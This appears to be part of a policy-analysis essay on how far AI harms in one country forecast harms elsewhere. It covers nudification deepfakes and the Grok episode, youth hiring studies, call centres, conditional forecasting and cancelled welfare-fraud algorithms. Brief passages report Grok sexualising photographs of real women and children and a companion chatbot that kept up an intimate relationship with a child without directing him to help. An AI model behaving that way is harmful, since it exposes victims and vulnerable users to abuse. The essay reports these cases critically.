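In 2023 students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which they shared in messaging groups. That October, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys had done the same to them. In August 2024 South Koreans discovered a network of Telegram groups, many organised by school or university, where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew.

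South Korean police recorded 297 sexual deepfake cases in the first seven months of 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023, which is nearly three times the monthly rate. The August publicity cannot explain the increase, because the count stops in July. The 180 cases also show that South Korea had the problem at about the same time as Spain and the United States, although foreign news coverage made it look like a later case.

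Then, in late December 2025, an update to Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let people sexualise photographs of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) contacted X, the social network where Grok posts, on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. xAI then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

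No country's experience of Grok could have warned the others, because they all got the update at the same time. The 2023 school cases had shown the type of harm two years earlier. They did not show that a large company would offer such a tool to the public on one of the world's biggest social networks, which mattered more for the scale of the harm. That one company was also able to reduce exposure in every country at once, as Google did when it stopped loan apps in its store from reading contacts.

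The harm from sexual deepfakes varies little from place to place because making and spreading one takes only an app, a photograph of the victim, someone who wants to make the image and, usually, a group chat to share it in. Most places with smartphones have all four. The app does not need to work in the local language or use local data, and no official has to approve anything. Robodebt, by contrast, could only happen where income records, benefit rules and official practice fitted together in a particular way.

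A person can be the victim of a sexual deepfake without ever using AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that the girls in Almendralejo never opened the app, so age checks and warnings aimed at its users could not have protected them. A low adoption rate does not protect non-users either. In a country where 5% of teenagers use such apps, the other 95% can still be victims, and one user with a class photograph can make images of 15 people. Forecasters should therefore measure exposure by how many children have photographs within reach of a user. A rate per user would be a poor guide to a child's risk.

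How often the harm occurs does vary between countries. The best cross-country figures come from a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. At least 1.2 million children in those countries said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* puts the share at 1 in 25 children in some of the countries, but this is the top of the range and should not be used as an estimate for a country outside the study. The figures depend on children knowing about the images and being willing to tell an interviewer, so they are probably too low, and by different amounts in each country.

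A more dramatic figure is harder to use. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) gives 4,700 American cases of AI-facilitated child abuse for 2023 and more than 67,000 for 2024. The Australian regulator's report traces the second number to the CyberTipline, the hotline to which American companies must report child abuse material. Those companies have customers worldwide, so the 67,000 are reports received in the United States, not cases that happened there. The fourteenfold rise may also partly reflect better detection by the companies.

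The early cases are a good guide to what will happen but a poor guide to how much victims will suffer afterwards. Once an image exists, law and local attitudes still affect whether a school acts, whether the police take a complaint, whether platforms remove the picture and how badly classmates treat the victim. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which began to apply this month, might also change the supply of apps.

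### Young workers in four countries

Many employers worldwide could use ChatGPT from November 2022, so economists in several countries have been looking for its effects on jobs over the same period. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records from the American company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

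Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), which is the gap the paper reports. By the same measure, the gap was 15% a year earlier. Most of it came from reduced hiring rather than from more young workers leaving their jobs. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

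The 19% gap does not mean that AI has cost 19% of young people their jobs, because someone who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one counts twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and 5 who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The gap is then 1 − 95/105, or nearly 10%, though all 200 people are still in work.

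The paper also doesn't show that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and that it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But they also found that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, that part of it emerged before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

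*Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Press reports on the study put the fall at 28% for junior staff in office occupations (Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026)) and at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29 (Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*). Firms that used AI intensively did not employ significantly fewer people overall than other firms.

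| Country | Whom the study covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Workers aged 22–25, from payroll records | Number employed in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap |
| France | Young people | Permanent hires, departures and total staff | Fewer hires in exposed occupations, fewer departures, no clear fall in staff |
| Denmark | Workers in 11 occupations | Earnings and hours | No significant effect |
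| Canada | New hires, young and old | Hiring in more and less exposed jobs | No broad evidence that AI substantially cut hiring |

The Danish study, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys about chatbot use to administrative registers of pay and hours. According to the summary in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), it did find higher productivity. The Canadian result comes from Statistics Canada. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a November 2026 Head Topics report on the result, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

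### Why the four results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, partly because they measure different things. The Danish researchers followed people who had jobs. If AI harms people mainly by reducing hiring, a survey of workers will miss those who were not hired. The American researchers also found little change in base pay, so the Danish earnings result does not contradict theirs.

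A fall in hiring is also not the same as a fall in employment. If a group of French firms has 1,000 young employees, of whom 300 leave and 300 arrive each year, a 28% fall in hiring means only 216 arrive. Employment then falls by 8%, to 916, if 300 still leave, but by only 2%, to 976, if departures drop to 240. Bergeaud and colleagues found that departures had declined, so the 28% in France cannot be compared with the 19% in the United States. The French figures also leave out temporary contracts, which some firms may have switched to.

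Dismissal law may explain some of the difference in the size of the effects, but it does not explain why studies in Canada and the United States reached different results. The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* predicts that effects will appear first in the United States because its firms adopt AI early and its labour market is relatively flexible. A French employer who finds it expensive to end a permanent contract has a reason to stop hiring before dismissing anyone. But American employers, who can usually dismiss people easily, have also cut back mainly on hiring. Denmark also makes dismissal fairly easy, and the study there found no effect on hours or pay.

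Differences in adoption are a better candidate, although the surveys are hard to reconcile. Mouabbi and Stumpner's *Entreprises françaises* (2026) compared firms in 12 euro-area countries and found that French firms reported markedly lower use of AI than the others, even after accounting for firm size and industry. French firms more often named data, privacy and ethics as obstacles. Yet Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. Such surveys count a firm as a user whether one accountant drafts emails with a chatbot or the firm has automated its help desk, so they are a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

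Even within one country, results can depend heavily on the choice of comparison. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), another American study, compared occupations whose exposure to AI had risen more over three years with others that had similar workforces, and found no significant change in employment or unemployment. The study covers workers of all ages, so it is consistent with a gap among the youngest, but a forecaster who had read only this paper would have applied a very different American result to other countries. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

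### Call centres and the Philippines

Call centres are a clearer test, because answering customers' questions was among the first things companies used chatbots for. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

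The Philippines does not yet fit that pattern. Its industry association said that contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, but both figures can be right. The association's count includes other outsourced office work, and a company that cuts its call centre in Ohio may keep a smaller one in Manila.

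Many Philippine call-centre workers serve customers abroad, so how many keep their jobs depends on whether American and other foreign companies keep buying their services or switch to AI. A forecaster who looked at AI adoption by Philippine firms would be measuring it in the wrong country. The American record is relevant because American clients make these decisions, even if the two labour markets have little else in common.

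### Which early cases predicted later ones

Anyone who had read about the sexual deepfakes in Almendralejo in 2023 could have predicted who would be harmed, by whom and how, in almost any country. But the scale of the Korean Telegram groups and of the Grok episode would have surprised them.

In the best-known American case involving a companion chatbot, a child was in an intimate relationship with a chatbot that did not direct him to help. The Australian regulator later found that none of the four services it questioned had robust age checks and that three did not refer users to help. This evidence cannot show whether Australian children who use these chatbots are as likely to die as American ones, and with so few Australian users, it may never do so.

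The American finding correctly predicted that in France and Britain, hiring of young people would suffer more in occupations exposed to AI, but Canadian and Danish researchers found no clear effect. Nobody can compare the sizes of the effects across countries, and the cause is still disputed even in the United States.

This ranking partly reflects how visible each harm is. A fake nude image is obviously made with AI, and its victim can usually be identified, but when an employer uses AI instead of advertising a job, the people who would have applied don't know they lost anything. Job losses in one country may therefore predict losses in another better than the evidence so far can show.

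### What would settle the jobs question

Researchers would first need to measure the same thing in each country. A good choice is the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who are in work and what they earn, taken from tax or payroll records that cover everyone. This avoids counting a change of career twice and includes people who were not hired. The records should start several years before November 2022 to show which occupations were already declining.

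Comparing countries could separate the effect of AI on young people's hiring from that of interest rates. This is difficult because ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, just as central banks were raising rates. But the 12 euro-area countries in Mouabbi and Stumpner's study share one central bank and differ in how much their firms use AI. If AI is reducing young people's hiring, the gap between more and less exposed occupations should be wider in the countries that use AI most, and France should have one of the narrower gaps. If interest rates are responsible, the gaps should bear little relation to AI use.

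Firms could provide the most direct evidence. Firms that choose to adopt AI differ from those that don't, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn, so comparing the two groups can mislead. A large employer introducing AI gradually could instead choose at random which branches get it first and record how many junior staff each branch hires over the next two years. If hiring fell 15% in the branches with AI and did not fall in the others, the employer would have measured an effect on its own hiring. Only the national records could show whether its competitors had hired the people it turned away.

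## Do warnings from abroad change what happens?

The forecasts tested so far concerned harms that occurred whether or not anyone had predicted them. A warning is meant to change an official's decision, so a successful warning can look wrong afterward. If an agency drops its software because of a foreign scandal, the predicted false accusations never happen, and the vendor can say that the critics exaggerated.

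### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, describes how three later scholars replied that a forecaster could in principle allow for this reaction and still be right.

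Suppose an agency spends more on safeguards when the forecast risk of a scandal is higher, so that the actual risk is 40% minus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 40% would be wrong because it would lower the risk to 16%, while a forecast of 25% would be correct because it would lead to a risk of 25%.

This solution fails if the agency makes an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose it cancels the software whenever the forecast exceeds 15%, and the risk is 40% if it goes ahead. Any forecast above 15% leads to a risk of zero, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 40%, so no single number can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections.

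A forecaster can avoid the trap by making the forecast conditional: "If the agency runs the software without individual review, the risk is 40%. If it cancels, the risk is zero." Both statements can be true whichever option the agency picks. Boeken and colleagues prove that the conditions have to cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. If the warning also led the agency to buy better wage data, the risk without review might be only 20%, and the forecast would be wrong even though its condition had been met. A useful warning therefore lists the main precautions a worried agency might take.

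### Scoring a forecast whose condition never arose

It is hard to tell a warning that worked from one that was wrong. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) cited Britain's 1970 election, which Labour lost after polls had pointed to a Labour landslide, and said that voters who expected the landslide did not bother to vote. But the polls may have been inaccurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, points out that separating the two explanations requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast, which nobody observes.

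Conditional forecasts have a similar problem. Epidemic modellers face it whenever they project infections at several levels of vaccination and the real level turns out to be something else. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the observed result into two parts:

forecast − observed result = (forecast − what would have happened under its condition) + (what would have happened − observed result)

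The first part is the forecaster's error. The second arises because the world did not follow the assumed condition.

Suppose a forecaster says that software without individual review will falsely accuse 10.5% of claimants. The agency takes fright and hires reviewers, and an audit finds a rate of 5%. The gap of 5.5 percentage points could have arisen in either of these ways:

| | Rate if nobody had reviewed cases | Forecaster's error | Effect of review |
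|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was too high | 8% | +2.5 points | 3 points |
| The forecast was too low | 14% | −3.5 points | 9 points |

The audit cannot tell these apart. In the second case the forecaster underestimated the danger, although most people would conclude the opposite.

Howerton and Lessler compare three ways of estimating a forecaster's error. The simplest is to score only the forecasts whose conditions roughly came true, as researchers did in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023). This leaves out the forecasts that changed policy most. Another is to rerun each forecaster's model with the level of review that agencies actually used, measure its errors in many places, and estimate how those errors vary with the level of review. Forecasters must rerun their models without using anything they learned after the original forecast.

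When the data are good enough, they prefer to compare places with different levels of review to estimate what would have happened without review. But they tested this method on 50 simulated locations, far more than the number of welfare agencies with known harm rates. If every agency heeded the warning, no unreviewed systems would be left to learn from.

Nobody can check the forecast for an option that the agency rejects, and a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose an agency will choose whichever of two designs has the lower forecast risk and will pay the forecaster by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the harm occurs, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Design A's true risk is 50% and design B's is 75%. An honest forecaster steers the agency to A and can expect a score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely puts A's risk at 80% steers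 the agency to B, the riskier design, and can expect 0.19, because an outcome with a 75% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Boeken and colleagues show that paying the forecaster partly according to how well the agency's choice turns out can remove this incentive.

### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab (2022) list 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned by September 2020. Of these, 33 were in North America, 11 in continental Europe, 10 in the United Kingdom and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Agencies had already put 31 of the systems into use, while 9 ended after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

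The team recorded every reason it could find for each decision, an average of 2.4 per system:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
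| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 |

Harm elsewhere is not on the list, but it appears in at least three of the case summaries. Police in the Swiss canton of Solothurn watched forces elsewhere use the burglary-prediction software PRECOBS, saw no clear benefit, and decided that it cost too much. A Massachusetts commission rejected risk scores for bail decisions for six reasons, including the risk of racial bias. It cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. Toronto's police chief stopped officers from using the facial recognition app Clearview AI after American reporting drew attention to it.

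Three of 61 is about 5%, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers did not look for foreign influence, and protesters may well have learned what to worry about from cases abroad. The list of cancellations also leaves out the clearest successes a warning could have, such as officials reading about Robodebt and never proposing a similar scheme.

Local test results seem to have influenced decisions more than foreign scandals did. The Swedish government switched off a system that could withhold unemployment payments after a review found that 10% to 15% of its decisions were wrong. A British project to predict gun and knife crime claimed up to 75% accuracy, but West Midlands Police measured 14% to 19% on their own data. Even after corrections, accuracy in the West Midlands was 38% at best, and the force's ethics committee rejected further development.

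### The ruling against SyRI

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government data to estimate who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Redden and colleagues date its use from 2008 and its legal basis from 2014. A coalition of privacy and civil rights groups sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court found that the law did not strike a reasonable balance between its social benefit and its interference with private life.

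The plaintiffs won under a legal standard, so they did not have to show that SyRI would have accused as many people as other systems had. Alston, the UN rapporteur who had warned of a digital welfare dystopia a few months earlier, sent the court a brief. His brief shows that international critics took part in the case, but not that foreign evidence decided it.

The ruling may be more useful abroad than a count of SyRI's errors would have been. The same article binds every member of the Council of Europe, so lawyers in France or Denmark can make the same argument without proving that their country resembles the Netherlands. But the Dutch district court's decision does not bind judges elsewhere, who might weigh the benefits of a similar system differently.

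### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, while the childcare benefits scandal was unfolding. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, quotes the city's welfare adviser Harry Bodaar: "We've learned from the things that happened before us." Amsterdam also had a failure of its own to learn from, a Fraud Scorecard that it and Leiden had once used to score applicants and that took account of gender, neighbourhood and parenthood.

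Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of those cases. Smart Check was meant to take over choosing whom to investigate. The city predicted that it would flag fewer people, find a greater proportion of cases with errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged people in different groups at similar rates. The city also ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do.

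| Who chose the cases | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally |
| Model in the live pilot | Women, among other groups |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality out did not prevent this, because other characteristics can be more common in some groups than in others. The developers then reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants who had made significant errors counted for less and Western applicants who had done so counted for more. In testing, this removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

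According to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, and the city scrapped the system. The bias between men and women had therefore reversed since the first test. One likely reason is that the developers had reweighted the data by nationality but not by sex. Another is that the model was trained on data about people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot covered new applicants.

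Amsterdam's past cases were an imperfect guide to its new ones, and a hypothetical example shows how that second difference could matter. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of honest applicants with several addresses and 5% of other honest applicants. If 20% of honest men and women in the old files have several addresses, the model wrongly flags 10% of each group. If the share among honest new applicants is 20% for men and 30% for women, the same model wrongly flags 10% of the men and 12.5% of the women.

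The earlier failures changed how Amsterdam developed its welfare fraud model. Rotterdam had never tested its model for bias and France's benefits agency had never audited its own, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam tested its model repeatedly and listed the pilot in the Dutch government's algorithm register. But the earlier failures did not persuade the city to abandon the idea, and it went ahead even though an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates asked it to stop in March 2022. The council argued that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

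Amsterdam still had a biased process after it cancelled the model. Caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and the city's test had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Britain tries again

The British government has its own failures to learn from. In 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told councils it wanted more of them to use "risk-based verification", which scores new housing benefit claims and sets how closely staff check them. Redden and colleagues found that four councils had dropped it in 2019 or 2020. North Tyneside stopped because the software often labelled low-risk claims as high-risk without giving a reason, which delayed payments. The other three had seen too little benefit for the money. Most of the claims that the DWP's later housing benefit algorithm flagged were correct.

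In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups protected by equality law. In a written answer published by UK Parliament, the minister gave none of these figures and denied only that AI refers claims directly for fraud investigation.

The MP's questions apply just as well to the model for choosing Universal Credit reviews, which the department was testing on live claims a month later. The department will need the same figures to know whether that model treats groups equally.

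The test lets forecasters make a conditional forecast that someone could score. A forecaster might predict that if the DWP uses this model nationally and refers as large a share of claims as the housing benefit algorithm did, at least half of the people the model flags will have correct claims. In the housing benefit pilot, one third of the people flagged had correct claims, and in ordinary use two thirds did. The department could let others check the forecast by publishing the outcomes of all the reviews. If it also reviewed a random sample of other claims, it could show whether the model finds errors more often than random selection would.

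### Bans and the evidence behind them

Santa Cruz, California, adopted PredPol in 2011, and in June 2020 its council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing and facial recognition. KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* reports that the police had already stopped using the software in 2017 under a new chief, Andy Mills, so the ban prevented its return rather than ending an ongoing harm.

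Mayor Justin Cummings, who proposed the ban, argued that biased policing produces biased data, a point academics and activists had made from research in many places. Mills told the council that predictive policing had put officers in conflict with communities, and supported a ban until researchers had proved the technology worked. PredPol's chief executive repeated the company's defence that it avoids arrest data and drug crime. Neither Mills nor Cummings is reported to have given a figure for harm in Santa Cruz.

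Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited two practices that people often discuss using foreign examples. One is social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour or personal traits and the score leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated area of life. The other is predicting that an individual will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act's recitals, which explain its reasons, cite dignity, equality and the presumption of innocence, but do not name China, Chicago or any other case.

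A European government could probably copy China's actual blacklist of debtors without breaking the EU's ban on social scoring, although commentators often presented the ban as a rejection of China's system. A law written in response to a misunderstood foreign system may therefore fail to prohibit what that system does.

The closest evidence on policing was European. Thomas (2024), in *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*, describes the EU AI Act's partial ban on predictive policing as a response to concerns that researchers and civil society groups had raised about systems in countries such as France, Germany and the Netherlands. The whole Act exempts national security, and the ban leaves out software that predicts where crime will occur, which many European forces use. Thomas considers this a serious gap and cites an analysis of more than 23,000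 forecasts made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 100 of which matched a reported crime of the predicted type. That hit rate, under 0.5%, is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, since most small areas have no crime on most shifts. A fairer test would compare the software's hit rate with the rate for areas chosen by an analyst.

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, responds to a harm that had already occurred within the EU, in the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023. The amendment containing the ban came into force in July 2026, about seven months after the Grok episode began. That timing suggests, but does not prove, that a sudden harm in many countries at once moved legislators faster than a vivid case in one town had.

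### Prevention or a change of form

These cases could be read optimistically, as evidence that warnings prevent harm. Amsterdam limited its model to a pilot and then ended it, Solothurn never bought PRECOBS, and SyRI is no longer in use. But the cases could also mean that warnings only change the form of systems that spread anyway. Spokane, in Washington state, abandoned one risk score for defendants awaiting trial and then adopted another. Kent's police considered building a replacement for PredPol, and the British Home Office promised to redesign the visa-sorting tool it had withdrawn.

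The Dutch record fits the pessimistic reading best. After the childcare scandal and the SyRI ruling, researchers quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) still think that known cases are "likely just the tip of the iceberg", because much profiling happens out of sight. They cite DUO, the student finance agency, which selected students with a migration background more often for checks on an allowance for students living away from home.

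The two readings are compatible, because a change of form can reduce harm. Suppose warnings stop no agency from buying fraud software, but lead half of them to add a review that removes three quarters of false accusations. If the agencies are of similar size, total false accusations fall by 37.5%. But if agencies change only the name of the software or the variables it uses, the harm may not fall at all. Amsterdam is the only case here with measurements of both the old and new processes, and they show one bias replacing another.

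There is better evidence that warnings influence design than that they stop adoption, and most of the evidence on both points concerns domestic warnings. Australia sent most of its Robodebt notices after Michigan's troubles had become public, but it is unclear whether anyone in the Australian government knew about those troubles, so the example may show only that the warning did not reach them.

An experiment could separate the two readings. A national audit office could identify 190 local agencies that are considering fraud software and randomly choose half to receive a briefing on how foreign systems failed. The other half would receive it two years later. This sample would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adoption from 50% to 30%. Auditors would then check a random sample of decisions at every agency, including those that had bought no software. If the briefed agencies bought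 less software or accused fewer honest people than the others, the warning would have prevented harm. If they bought different software and accused just as many honest people, the warning would have changed only the form of the harm.
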